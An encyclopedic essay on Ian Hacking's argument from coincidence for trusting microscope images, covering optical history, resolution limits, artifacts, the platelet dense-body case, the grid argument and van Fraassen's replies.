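# The argument from coincidence for trusting what microscopes show

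## How microscopes form images, and how they mislead (to 1980)

The argument from coincidence is an argument in the philosophy of science for believing what scientific instruments show. Its best-known version comes from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued in the early 1980s that when microscopes built on unrelated physical principles show the same tiny structure, it would be too great a coincidence for them all to be wrong in the same way. He was writing against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought that people can do science without believing in things too small to see with the naked eye. More recently, the question of whether to trust instruments has come up again with the tools researchers use to look inside artificial neural networks.

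Much of the dispute is about *artifacts*, which are features of an image or result that the instrument, the preparation or the analysis produced and that are absent from the thing under study. *Preparation* is anything a microscopist does to a specimen before imaging it, such as fixing it with chemicals that harden it, drying, slicing, staining or freezing it. Telling artifacts from structure is everyday work in a microscopy laboratory, but for the instrument's first two centuries its users had little evidence to help them do it.

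### Bad lenses

The first microscopes caused a popular stir, but the technology then stalled. Ian Hacking's *Microscopes* (1983) dates the first high point to around 1660 and the next major advance to around 1870. In between, the microscope was largely a toy, and the box of ready-mounted specimens that came with it might cost more than the instrument.

The lenses caused much of the trouble. Lens-makers shaped glass by random rubbing, which gives a spherical surface, and a spherical surface does not bring all the light from one point back to one point. How far a ray bends depends on the sine of the angle at which it strikes the glass, and the rays share a focus only where that sine is practically equal to the angle. The two differ by little more than a tenth of one per cent at 5 degrees, but by about 17 per cent at 60 degrees. Light from the outer part of the lens therefore focuses at a different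 place from light from the middle, and a point on the specimen becomes a smear. Christiaan Huygens understood this defect, called spherical aberration, in the seventeenth century and knew in principle how to cancel it by combining convex and concave lenses, but workable combinations took a long time to develop.

Chromatic aberration occurs because glass bends blue light more than red. The two colours focus at different distances, so a sharp image in one overlaps a blurred image in the other. Isaac Newton had written that a lens free of this fault was physically impossible, which discouraged people from trying to make one. Flint glass bends light differently from ordinary glass, and pairing a lens of each can cancel the error for one chosen red and one chosen blue. John Dollond brought out such a pair in 1758, using an idea that Hacking says he pirated.

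Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist whom many regard as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. When people observe in obscure conditions, he wrote, "each sees in his own way and according as he is affected". Hacking, though not opposed to microscopes, calls the ban perfectly sensible for its time, because the instrument then mostly showed artifacts of its own optics. Even in the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules, which were in fact artifacts, belonged to living matter or to the instrument.

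### Abbe and the limit of resolution

In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist at Jena who worked for Carl Zeiss's optical firm, showed that diffraction, the spreading of light when it passes fine detail, plays a part in forming a microscope's image. People had long thought of a microscope as a stronger magnifying glass, whose lenses enlarge a pattern in which the parts of the specimen that let less light through look darker.

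A grating is a plate ruled with fine, evenly spaced lines. Some of the light goes straight through it, and the rest is diffracted, leaving at fixed angles on either side as first-order beams, second-order beams and so on. The closer the lines, the wider the angles. Abbe treated every specimen as if it consisted of such gratings. The image forms where the direct and diffracted light meet again behind the objective (the lens next to the specimen) and interfere, so the objective must catch both. If it catches only the direct beam, the field is evenly bright and the lines don't appear. In a teaching exercise from Zeiss, students can see these beams by focusing on a ruled grating, removing the eyepiece and looking at the back of the objective through a small telescope. The beams appear as a bright central spot with a series of spectra to its right and left.

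The resolution limit follows in a few lines, which DoITPoMS, a set of teaching pages on materials science, gives in this form. Let the lines of the grating lie a distance d apart, and let α be half the angle of the widest cone of light that the objective accepts. The most favourable arrangement tilts the illumination until the direct beam just enters at one edge of the lens and the first-order beam just enters at the opposite edge. For a first-order beam, light from neighbouring slits must differ in path by exactly one wavelength λ, so

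d sin α + d sin α = λ, and hence d = λ / (2 sin α).

With any closer spacing the diffracted beam misses the lens. A drop of oil between specimen and objective shortens the wavelength there by the oil's refractive index n, which turns the limit into d = λ / (2n sin α). The product n sin α is the numerical aperture, or NA:

d = λ / (2 × NA).

Good oil-immersion objectives reach an aperture of 1.4, according to Zeiss' *Numerical Aperture and Resolution*. With an oil of index 1.51 this means a cone whose half-angle is about 68 degrees, so there is little room left for improvement. For green light of 550 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre),

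d = 550 / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 196 nanometres.

A typical bacterium is five or ten times as long as that, and a cell membrane is far thinner, at under 10 nanometres. The resolution limit depends a little on the criterion for telling two points apart. Zeiss also lists 240 nanometres for the same lens, based on when the eye can make out a dip in brightness between neighbouring points.

According to the historical review *Recognizing the diffraction limit*, Abbe's 56-page article contained no formulas in mathematical notation. Hermann von Helmholtz published the mathematical proofs the next year. Abbe mistakenly thought that objects which give off their own light were exempt from the diffraction limit, though he added that this hardly mattered as long as there were no microscopic fireflies. Fluorescence microscopy later made specimens give off their own light, and the limit holds for them too. No ordinary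 light microscope in use by 1980, however it produced contrast, could therefore resolve details below roughly the same size. Methods that get round the limit by switching fluorescent markers on and off came only in the 1990s.

Losing part of the diffracted light can add false detail to an image as well as blur it. *Pioneers in Optics* describes an inexpensive kit of slotted stops, proposed by Abbe in 1876, that let through only chosen beams. One stop passes the direct beam and the second-order beams but blocks the first-order ones. The second-order beams of a grating leave at exactly the same angles as the first-order beams of a grating twice as fine, so the image shows sharp, regular lines at half the true spacing. Half of these lines don't exist on the plate. J. W. Stephenson published detailed experimental tests of Abbe's theory, including the artifacts, in 1877.

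### Five ways of getting contrast

Most living matter is transparent, which was as much of an obstacle as limited resolution. Hacking judged that the surge of discoveries after 1860 owed more to the new aniline dyes than to Abbe. But most of these dyes are strong poisons, so a stained cell is usually dead and quite possibly damaged. According to MBL's *Resolving the Inside of Cells*, biologists before 1900 did not know which of the structures they saw in cells were real and which came from the preparation.

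One solution was to use a property of light other than absorption. A polarizing microscope has one filter below the specimen that passes only light vibrating in one direction, and a second filter above it, set at right angles, that blocks this light and leaves the field black. Some materials, including muscle fibres, are birefringent, which means they change the polarization of light passing through them. Part of that light then gets past the second filter, so the fibres appear bright without any dye.

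The phase-contrast microscope makes visible cells that absorb no light but vary in refractive index. Light that crosses a denser part of the cell comes out slightly late, a delay the eye cannot detect. The microscope separates the direct waves from the diffracted ones and delays one set by a fixed amount. When the two sets recombine, the differences in timing become differences in brightness. Frits Zernike derived the method from Abbe's theory in 1934 and won the Nobel Prize for it in 1953, according to the history site MacTutor.

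In fluorescence microscopy, the specimen, or a dye attached to it, absorbs light of one colour and gives off light of another. A filter removes the original light, so only the glow reaches the eye.

Transmission electron microscopes, which date from the 1930s, use electrons instead of light. Magnetic lenses focus a beam of electrons after it has passed through the specimen, and dense material looks dark because it scatters electrons out of the beam. Electrons have such a short wavelength that resolution can approach a tenth of a nanometre, but the specimen must be very thin and sit in a vacuum. A cell is thick and mostly water, so biologists usually had to fix it, dry it, embed it in resin, slice it and stain it with heavy metals first.

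| Microscope | What in the specimen it responds to | Usual preparation | Typical artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-field | Absorption of light, mostly by dyes | Fixing, slicing, staining | Dead or distorted cells, clumps of dye; coloured fringes; false lines when the lens misses diffracted light |
| Polarizing | Birefringence | Often none | Parts that vanish when the specimen is turned; stray light from strained glass |
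| Phase-contrast | Differences in refractive index and thickness | Little; works on thin living cells | Bright halos round edges; broad objects that fade towards the middle |
| Fluorescence | Light given off by the specimen's own molecules or by added dyes | Usually labelling with a dye | Dye in the wrong place; background glow; fading under the lamp |
| Transmission electron | Scattering of electrons by dense material | Fixing, drying, embedding, thin slicing, heavy-metal staining | Shrinkage, membranes rearranged by the fixative, deposits of stain, damage from the beam |

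### Artifacts of the instrument and artifacts of the preparation

The last column mixes two kinds of error. A halo in a phase-contrast image arises between the specimen and the eye. It corresponds to nothing on the slide, and it disappears when the microscopist moves the slide to a fluorescence microscope. But a membrane that crumpled while the cell was drying really is crumpled on the slide, and any microscope with enough resolution and contrast will correctly show it that way. The image does not match the cell as it was when alive.

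Comparing instruments is therefore a good check on instrument artifacts but a poor one on preparation artifacts, unless the preparation changes too. The two kinds of artifact are not perfectly distinct, since a fluorescent dye is both part of the preparation and the source of the light, and an electron beam may alter the specimen it images.

Microscopists can also mistake a real structure for an artifact. Alan Eugene Davis collected cases from colleagues in *Microscopic Artifacts In The History Of Biology*, and in the fullest, Tina Carvalho admits to this mistake. She had worked for nearly ten years on copepods, small planktonic crustaceans, and her electron micrographs of one awkward species kept showing onion-like whorls of membrane. According to textbooks, such whorls were "myelin bodies", which form when fatty molecules come loose during fixation and settle again in layers, and invertebrates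 had no myelin, the membrane wrapping that insulates nerve fibres in vertebrates. So when an undergraduate brought her the same whorls, Carvalho had her repeat the preparation, and the whorls reappeared. The student then pointed out that each had a nerve fibre in the middle, as real myelin would.

The wrappings were still there, orderly and extensive, when ultrarapid freezing replaced the usual chemical fixation. This showed they were real. Seeing them every time had not been enough, because a fixative can produce the same damage every time. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 1999. The curved bacteria now called *Helicobacter pylori* had a similar history. Microscopists had noticed them around stomach ulcers since the late nineteenth century, but others dismissed them as artifacts or contamination.

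### Does anyone see through a microscope?

Biologists who argue over a whorl of membrane agree that a cell has some structure and disagree only about whether the whorl is part of it. Philosophers asked the more general question of whether a microscope ever gives grounds for believing in things that nobody can perceive without one. Abbe's theory had already unsettled some microscopists, among them a president of the Royal Microscopical Society who concluded that microscopic and ordinary vision could not be compared. In 1943 the philosopher Gustav Bergmann wrote that when he looked through a microscope, all he saw was a patch of colour creeping through the field like a shadow over a wall.

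Grover Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), replied that on this reasoning people who wear spectacles do not see physical things either. He described a series running from looking through a vacuum, through a windowpane, spectacles and binoculars, to low-power and then high-power microscopes. No step in it separates observing from inferring. People may draw a line for convenience, and someone testing a microscope's resolving power will draw it in a different place from someone using that microscope to study cells. But Maxwell argued that things do not begin or cease to exist as the line moves, and that what spectacles reveal exists just as fully as what the naked eye sees. He found the same continuity in the objects, since molecules range from hydrogen through proteins to diamonds, which are single molecules large enough to hold. Carnap (1966) also described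 observation as a continuum with no sharp dividing line, but he did not want to draw Maxwell's conclusion about what exists.

Maxwell was defending a form of scientific realism. Van Fraassen, who rejected realism, defined it in *The Scientific Image* (1980) as the view that science aims to give "a literally true story of what the world is like" and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, his own view is that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they say about observable things and events is true, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. A constructive empiricist takes a theory's talk of molecules literally and may work with it, but can accept the theory without deciding whether molecules exist.

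Van Fraassen calls a thing *observable* if human beings can perceive it without instruments. His rough guide is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which, if it is present to us, we observe it. *The Deep Black Sea* (Muller 2004) shows that, taken literally, this makes microbes on the unlit sea floor observable, because nobody is ever in front of them and the conditional is trivially true. The natural repair is to ask what we *would* observe if the thing *were* in front of us. The moons of Jupiter are then observable, because an astronaut could fly there and see them without a telescope. A blood platelet is not, because it is too small to see with the naked eye from any position. Similarly, a jet that leaves a trail in the sky is observable, because we can wait for it to land and see it, but an electron that leaves a track in a cloud chamber (a vessel of vapour in which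 passing particles leave visible streaks) is not.

Van Fraassen agreed with Maxwell that "observable" is vague, but answered that a vague word is still usable if there are clear cases on both sides. He took the limits of observation to be those of the human body considered as a measuring apparatus, which physics and biology have to find. Paul Churchland objected in 1985 that it is an accident that people can choose where they are but not how large they are, and that so much should not depend on it. Van Fraassen replied that the line marks only a difference in how far our beliefs need to go, not a division in nature. His position is consistent, but it gives a reader who already trusts the microscope little reason to limit belief to what people can observe unaided.

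Realists usually argue from the visible to the invisible by inference to the best explanation, the rule that one may conclude that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In van Fraassen's own example, one hears scratching in the wall at night, the cheese disappears, and one infers a mouse. He accepted this inference, but a mouse is observable, so believing that there is one amounts to believing that everything observable is as if there were one. The example therefore cannot show which of these beliefs people infer when the explanation mentions electrons. He added that false theories often explain very well, as Newton's theory of gravitation explained the tides, and later that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot.

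Anyone who concludes that a cell contains a structure because several microscopes show it seems to be relying on this rule. Hacking shared some of van Fraassen's suspicion of the rule, but maintained that his argument from coincidence was not a case of it.

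## Hacking's two arguments: dense bodies and the shrunken grid (1981–1983)

Hacking published his case in a 1981 article, "Do We See Through a Microscope?", and again in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, credited him with starting to redress the balance between experiment and theory after a long period in which people who studied science wrote mostly about theory. Hacking's chapter contains two arguments for trusting microscopes. One starts from then-unidentified dots in blood cells, and the other from a metal grid whose pattern people had drawn. They are easy to confuse because both use the same kind of grid.

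### Dots in a blood platelet

Platelets are small blood cells, 2 to 4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across, that clump together to stop bleeding. A low-power electron microscope shows small dark dots in them, which microscopists called dense bodies only because they are dense to electrons and so look dark without any stain. The dots moved and changed in density as cells developed or became diseased, so biologists guessed that they might be important in the biology of blood. But they might have been artifacts of the electron microscope, and Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were.

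The obvious test was to look for the same dots using a different physical process. As Hacking describes it, the microscopist fixes slices of platelets onto a tiny metal grid with a capital letter in each square, and takes electron micrographs of them. The microscopist then selects the specimens whose dots form a particularly striking pattern, treats them with a fluorescent stain, and photographs them again through a fluorescence microscope. The letters show up in both photographs, so if a cell lies in square P, the microscopist can go back to that square and be sure of comparing the same part of the same cell.

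The dots, the grid and the general structure of the cell were in the same places in both photographs. Skaer had expected the opposite result, and five minutes after he began examining the finished micrographs, he knew he had been wrong. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain the match.

The two instruments were well suited to the comparison, because an electron microscope at low resolution is about as powerful as a light microscope at high resolution. Even so, later measurements put a dense body at about 150 nanometres across, slightly below the resolution limit of 196 nanometres for green light. A fluorescence microscope would therefore have shown each one as a blurred spot, with a definite position but no reliable shape. The two images shared the arrangement of the dots, which was enough for Hacking because he thought of a micrograph as a map. A good map, once the viewer has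 discounted the known artifacts, shows parts of the specimen in essentially their real spatial relations.

Hacking then gave the argument from coincidence. One microscope uses transmitted electrons and the other uses re-emitted light, and these processes have almost nothing in common. It would be "a preposterous coincidence", he wrote, if they repeatedly produced the same pattern and the pattern were an artifact of both. He added that nobody in a laboratory goes through this reasoning. People look at the pairs of micrographs, see the dots in the same places and consider the matter settled.

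The conclusion is only that the dots are not artifacts of the electron microscope, because something at those places in the slice both stops electrons and takes up the dye. It does not follow that the dots are organs of the cell, that they do anything, or that they were there when the cell was alive. Reaching this conclusion did not require knowing what the dots were, and Hacking said that microscopy alone would never fully explain them.

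Hacking also mentioned that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. This is not evidence against them if the other techniques respond to properties they lack. But anyone who counts agreements between instruments should first ask which instruments ought to show the structure if it exists.

### How unlikely is a match by chance?

Hacking put no number on the coincidence, but it is easy to estimate one with a simple model. Draw a square of 10 by 10 cells over the picture of a platelet, and let 10 dots fall into different cells, with every arrangement equally likely. The number of possible arrangements is

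(100 × 99 × 98 × … × 91) / (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

If the second instrument also scatters 10 dots at random, independently of the first, the probability that the two patterns coincide is about 1 in 17 trillion.

Even an imperfect match is very unlikely to occur by chance. There are 45 ways to choose which 8 of the 10 dots agree and 4,005 ways to place the other 2 in the 90 remaining grid cells, which makes 180,225 arrangements with exactly 8 agreements. Another 900 arrangements agree on 9 dots, and 1 agrees on all 10. The probability of at least 8 agreements is therefore 181,126 in 17 trillion, or about 1 in 96 million. With only 5 dots, a more typical number for a platelet, the probability is about 1 in 75 million that one platelet matches perfectly and 1 in 5.7 × 10¹⁵ that two platelets both do.

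In real cells, other structures take up room, which makes some arrangements likelier than others and a chance match somewhat more likely than the model implies. Picking out specimens with striking patterns does not weaken the case, because the microscopist picked them from the electron micrographs before the fluorescence images existed. The case would be weaker if someone had searched thousands of pairs of images and reported only those that matched.

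The calculation rules out two unconnected accidents but not a shared cause, which would produce the same false pattern in both images and make a match as likely as a real structure would. Suppose that before the comparison someone thinks the dots are equally likely to be real or artifacts, and that if they are artifacts, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a single cause put them in both images. After the match, the probability that the dots are real is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 99 per cent. If the chance of a single cause is 1 in 5, the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. Replacing the 17 trillion with a million makes no noticeable difference to either figure. Once there are enough dots to rule out luck, the strength of the argument depends on how likely a shared cause is.

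Skaer's comparison used the same slice in both instruments, so their agreement could not show whether cutting, drying or chemicals had created the dots. Bacteriologists had this problem with a supposed structure called the mesosome. The electron beam might also have created the dots, since in Hacking's account it struck the slice before the dye was added. If the beam had scorched the slice in spots, and those spots had taken up the dye, the fluorescence microscope would have shown damage that the electron microscope had caused.

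### What dense bodies turned out to be

Later research makes both possibilities very unlikely. In *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease*, a review of a group of bleeding disorders, Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues (2020) credit Skaer and his co-workers with the first study of dense bodies to combine fluorescence and electron microscopy, published in 1981. Hacking had probably watched this work, although the review describes whole platelets spread on a film and he describes slices.

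Skaer's dye was mepacrine, which binds to ATP and ADP, small molecules that store energy in cells and that platelets also use as signals. The dense bodies look dark in the electron microscope mainly because they contain calcium. So the two microscopes were detecting different substances inside the same dense bodies. Skaer and his co-workers also showed that mepacrine was specific to the dense bodies and did not mark lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste.

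The dye makes the dots without an electron beam. Living platelets take it up from the surrounding fluid, store it in their dense bodies, and release it when stimulated. Laboratories measure this by recording how brightly the platelets glow before and after stimulation.

Biologists now usually call dense bodies dense granules. According to Dupuis and colleagues, they contain calcium at very high concentration, large amounts of ATP and ADP, and, across all platelets, 90 per cent of the body's circulating serotonin. When a platelet is activated, its granules fuse with its outer membrane and empty their contents into the blood, which makes nearby platelets join the clump. Biochemists had already begun to work on the contents separately. *An improved method for the isolation of dense storage granules from human platelets* reports that serotonin was 40 to 60 times as concentrated in granules collected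 from broken-up platelets as in the broken-up platelets as a whole.

The preparation is now also an unlikely source of the dots. In the standard method, a technician touches a coated grid to a drop of plasma for a few minutes, rinses it in water and lets it dry in the air, with no fixative or stain. Fixing the platelets with aldehydes darkens the background and makes the granules hard to count. The remaining suspect is drying, but platelets from people with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome contain almost no dense granules when examined in the same way. This inherited disorder, which combines bleeding with albinism, is caused by a mutation in one of the genes for the proteins that build such compartments. If drying alone created the dots, these patients' platelets should have them too.

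The dots also appear when researchers change the preparation. Electron cryotomography, in which researchers freeze a specimen and image it from many angles, gave an average of 5.5 dense granules per platelet in 30 platelets from six healthy people. Two methods that remove thin layers from a block and build a three-dimensional picture gave averages of 5.5 and 8.0.

Researchers agree much less about how many granules a healthy platelet contains. One laboratory that counted them in whole dried platelets gave a normal range of 1.2 to 4.0 for 113 adults, and another gave 4.9 to 8.2 for 60 men. Observers also have to decide which dark objects to count, and they leave out thin veils, fuzzy balls and chains of small beads, some of which contain much the same calcium and phosphorus as a true granule. Platelets do not release the fuzzy balls or the chains when researchers add thrombin, an enzyme that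 sets off clotting. Hacking defined a dense body as anything that shows up dark without a stain, which would include all of these. To tell the granules from the other dark objects, biologists had to find out what the granules do.

Researchers still pair fluorescence microscopy with electron microscopy. *Human platelets contain a pool of free zinc in dense granules* used fluorescent probes that show up as bright points, and an electron microscope that identifies elements from the X-rays they emit, to look for zinc. The study included platelets from patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, which lack dense granules and so provide a natural comparison.

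### Four differences from the usual argument for realism

Many realists argue that the success of science would be inexplicable if its theories were false. Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's version, that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Hacking knew his talk of coincidence would remind readers of this argument. He said his own was much more local, and gave four reasons.

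The usual argument moves from observational statements to things that only a theory describes, such as electrons. Hacking's argument needs no theoretical language, because "dense body" means only something that looks dense under an electron microscope. He is not concerned with explanation either. In his view, saying that some definite kind of thing of unknown nature is responsible for the dots does not explain why they keep appearing in the same places. He also does not rely on a theory that predicts a wide range of phenomena, so he has no impressive record of predictions to account for.

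The reason Hacking thought perhaps most important is that the alternatives differ. In the general debate about realism, the choice is between a real but unobservable thing and a mere "tool of thought". In the laboratory, everyone agrees that there are dots on the micrograph, and the question is whether they come from the specimen or the instrument.

This last difference is substantial. A biologist who asks whether a dot is an artifact can change the instrument or the preparation and may get an answer, as Skaer did, but nobody can run such a test on whether electrons in general are only tools of thought. The point about explanation is less convincing. An accidental match is preposterous only by comparison with another account, that something in the cell is producing both patterns, and that account looks like an explanation of the match. Hacking likewise denied that his argument for the reality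 of electrons, elsewhere in the same book, was an inference to the best explanation, but Miller thinks it can be read as one.

### The argument of the grid

Hacking offered the argument of the grid as a "philosopher's aside". Van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because people could travel to them, but nobody can shrink to the size of a platelet. Hacking responded with a case in which people shrink the object instead.

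Hacking used the lettered grids from the platelet comparison. To make one, a manufacturer draws a very large grid in pen and ink with a letter in the corner of each square, reduces the drawing photographically, and deposits metal on the tiny image. The finished grid is a disc, barely visible to the naked eye, that Hacking could hold in tweezers. Through almost any kind of microscope, he saw the same squares and letters that someone had drawn on a large scale.

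The reasoning has a different structure from the argument about dense bodies:

1. People drew the original and could see that it was a labelled grid.
2. The process of reduction is reliable and preserves the pattern.
3. So the disc in the tweezers has the structure of a labelled grid.
4. The microscope shows a labelled grid.
5. So, in this case at least, the microscope shows what is really there.

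Nobody knew beforehand what the cell contained when the dense bodies were observed, and the evidence was that two instruments agreed. The maker of the grid knows what it should look like before anyone looks, so the argument needs only one microscope. Hacking relied on this knowledge, saying he could trust what he saw "because we made the grid to be just that way".

Hacking then added an argument from coincidence. People can check the disc with any of a dozen kinds of microscope, which form their images by unrelated processes. Anyone who denies that the disc is a grid must believe that the shrinking process turned a grid into something else, and that 12 different microscopes all make it look like a grid. Only a malign demon, of the kind Descartes imagined deceiving him about everything, could make these 13 unrelated processes mislead us together. This is the same argument as the one about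 dense bodies, but here it supports a conclusion that Hacking had already drawn from the maker's knowledge.

Hacking applied the idea of maker's knowledge to microscopes too. Their makers know in principle how each one will work because optics is so well understood, and they spend years removing faults from prototypes before it goes on sale. Light microscopes can use polarization, phase, absorption or fluorescence, which he argued are essentially unrelated aspects of light. He called this the disunity of science, at least at the level of phenomena. His most extreme case was the acoustic microscope, then still in development, which forms an image from very high-frequency sound and responds to the specimen's density, stiffness and viscosity.

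The argument depends mostly on its second step. Hacking said he knew the manufacture was reliable because people can check the results with a microscope, so van Fraassen accused him of circular reasoning.

A metal grid is flat, solid and opaque, and drying does not change it, so it is a good test for faults in the instrument but not for the effects of preparation on a wet, transparent cell. It is also coarse. Platelet laboratories commonly use grids with 200 squares to the inch, or one square every 127 micrometres, which is more than 800 times the width of a dense body. If Hacking's grids were similar, they show that a microscope gives a true picture of large, high-contrast shapes, but not that it can be trusted with a dot near its limit of resolution. Comparing instruments is a better way to test that.

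### Interfering with the specimen

Hacking thought philosophers were wrong to imagine a microscope as a box with a light at one end and a hole to peer through at the other. He gave his alternative the heading "Don't just peer: interfere." In his example, beginners confuse dust with the salivary gland of a fruit fly, and learn the difference only once they begin dissecting flies under the microscope themselves. Hacking compared this to learning to see under water, which a diver does by swimming about, and to the philosopher George Berkeley's theory that people see in three dimensions only after learning what it is like to move around and touch things.

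Hacking's main example was microinjection. The experimenter makes a fine glass needle by hand under the microscope and pushes it through the wall of a cell. Turning a screw on a plunger of ordinary size then makes fluid ooze from the needle's tip inside the cell. A clumsy experimenter bursts the cell. Turning the screw by hand has an effect at the right place and moment in the image, and we would not expect an optical artifact such as a halo to respond like this. Franklin made the general point that when someone intervenes and observes the predicted effect, there is more reason to believe both that the apparatus works and that the observation is correct.

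Interfering with a specimen supports belief differently from agreement between instruments, because it does not require a second instrument. But like agreement, it cannot by itself rule out artifacts of preparation. If preparation had created a clump in a dead cell, one could still push the clump about with a needle. Manipulation shows that something is there to be moved, and it works best as evidence for structures in living cells.

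### Chemistry and knowledge of the instrument

Biochemistry mattered to Hacking at least as much. He wrote that biologists are more convinced by how microscopy fits with chemistry than by the theory of the instrument, since the structures they see turn out to have distinct chemical properties. He thought biological microscopy would be blind without biochemistry. He repeated the molecular biologist Gunther Stent's story that in March 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. Stent said that the title made no sense at the time. Too little was known about what a gene is for anyone to recognise one in the picture.

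Hacking gave the theory of the instrument a smaller role. People need some theory to build a microscope, he said, but not to use one, and few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. An interference microscope, for example, puts false fringes around objects, and a user can learn to ignore them without knowing what causes them. Hacking took another example from the philosopher Heinz Post. Physicists first thought the images from a field emission microscope were something like shadows of molecules and later decided they were diffraction patterns, but they continued to regard the images as correct pictures of the molecules.

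Post's example shows that belief in an image can outlast the theory behind it, but not that the belief was justified, since people can also hold on to a mistake when theories change. Hacking also needed some physics, because his argument from coincidence requires that the processes be unrelated, and physics gives people reason to think they are. Franklin conceded that what counts as a different microscope may depend on theory, but thought the argument still worked because different instruments have different backgrounds and different systematic errors. This seems right for electrons and fluorescence, where very little physics is needed.

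### Hacking's own qualifications

Hacking said that when several physical systems show the same structure, this is an excellent reason for calling it real but "not conclusive reason". He compared this to seeing dark patches on a road on a hot day. If they stay in the same place when someone looks from several positions, the natural conclusion is that they are puddles and not a mirage. That conclusion may still be wrong, and he said that people make similar mistakes with microscopes. He treated coincidence as only one basis for trusting a microscope, "a compelling visual element" alongside interference, chemistry and a long record of finding and removing artifacts.

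Franklin accepted the answer but called it incomplete. Sometimes only one kind of instrument can detect a thing, and sometimes, as with a radio telescope pointed at the sky, scientists have little or no prospect of interfering with the object. They then have to rely on other strategies. They can check that the apparatus reproduces known effects, including artifacts they know should appear. They can also rule out plausible sources of error one at a time, or argue from the statistics of the results.

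Hacking recommended saying that we see *with* a microscope, but admitted that this way of talking does not prove that the things seen are real. Physicists talk of seeing neutrinos, for example, and that does not show that neutrinos exist. He also considered a reader who had accepted van Fraassen's constructive empiricism and now came to count everything a light microscope shows as observable. This reader would have changed where the observable ends, but could still hold all of van Fraassen's main philosophical positions about the unobservable.

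## Van Fraassen's first reply: calibration, common input and circularity (1985–2003)

In 1985 Paul Churchland and Clifford Hooker published *Images of Science*, a volume in which ten realists criticised van Fraassen's philosophy and he answered them. It reprinted Hacking's 1981 article. Van Fraassen's answer, *Empiricism in the Philosophy of Science*, devotes about two of its 64 pages to Hacking's arguments about microscopes. Kusch (2015), in *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work*, sets out the reply's four points. Van Fraassen suggested that microscopes may agree because people have adjusted them to agree, and that similar images may come simply from putting the same specimen into similar devices. He called the argument of the grid circular, and he said that it was an inference to the best explanation, though Hacking thought otherwise. He did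 not respond to the argument from interfering with the specimen.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive empiricism is not a rule about what individuals ought to believe. In van Fraassen's view, someone who believes in dense bodies goes further than science requires but is not irrational. He had to show only that someone who declines to believe in them is not irrational either. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, connects this with William James's remark that the duty to gain truths and the duty to avoid errors conflict. A point that defends the agnostic may therefore give a biologist no reason to doubt a micrograph, and a point that ought to worry the biologist may have nothing to do with constructive empiricism.

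### Adjusting microscopes until they agree

Calibrating an instrument means adjusting or judging it by whether it gives results that people already take to be correct. Van Fraassen pointed out that microscopists may have used one kind of microscope as the standard for another. If so, it is no coincidence that the two give similar images, and they do not provide independent evidence of a structure.

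This worry is realistic, because someone building a new microscope will probably look first at familiar specimens and treat any odd result as a fault to correct. Removing faults from a prototype requires some idea of what a correct image looks like.

But calibration on some specimens does not by itself produce agreement on a new one. If two people rehearse a story about a robbery, the rehearsal explains why their accounts of the robbery match, but not why their accounts of a later fire also match. Similarly, nobody can build the positions of ten dots in an unexamined platelet into a microscope by adjusting it on a familiar specimen.

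We can estimate how much of a match could come from adjusting the photographs. To lay one photograph over another, a person may shift it, turn it and enlarge it, and matching two points is enough to fix all three. In the simple model from the previous section, 10 dots are scattered over 100 cells. If the person aligns the photographs by two of the dots, those two match by design, but there are still about 157 billion ways to place the other eight in the remaining 98 cells. Even if the person tries all 90 ways of pairing two chosen dots in one photograph with two in the other, the probability of a complete match by chance is only about 1 in 1.7 billion. In Richard Skaer's comparison, he could align the photographs by the metal grid and the outline of the cell, so he did not need to use any dots.

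A researcher might also tune the method, for example by trying one dye after another and keeping the one whose spots match the electron micrograph. If each dye has a 1 in 17 trillion chance of matching by accident, the chance that at least one of 100 dyes does so is at most 1 in 170 billion. Such tuning becomes a serious problem when the researcher tries a great many settings or counts a loose resemblance as a match.

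Calibration is more dangerous when an error follows a rule. Suppose one microscope stretches every image by 10 per cent in one direction, and the maker of a second microscope adjusts it until it gives the same shapes. The two will then agree about every new specimen, and both will be wrong about proportions. So calibration can explain why two instruments agree about size and shape, but not why both show a dot in one place and none in another, unless the specimen itself differs between the two places.

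This objection applies to anyone who relies on images, realist or not. The practical remedy is to compare the instruments on specimens that were not used to adjust them. Skaer's platelets seem to have provided such a test.

### The same specimen in both microscopes

Van Fraassen next argued that we don't need the supposed structure to explain why the images are similar. Both microscopes received the same input and have similar mechanisms, so they produced similar images. On this account the images need not be faithful pictures of anything.

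This is correct when the mechanisms are similar. Any two light microscopes spread a speck smaller than about 200 nanometres into a round blur. If the speck is actually a short rod, or two specks side by side, both images will be wrong in the same way. Two light microscopes fitted with identical Abbe slotted stops will also show the same false lines.

Hacking's example is different because electron scattering and fluorescence have so little in common. If the slice were uniform, nothing would make either process mark one spot rather than another. A common input can explain the match only if it varies from place to place and the variations lie where the dots appear. Explaining the match this way means accepting that the specimen has structure.

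The concession is small, but Hacking did not ask for much more. Duncan and Lugg (1988), whose review of *Images of Science* largely sided with van Fraassen, argued that someone can detect an object without knowing what it is. Hacking had thought the same about dense bodies.

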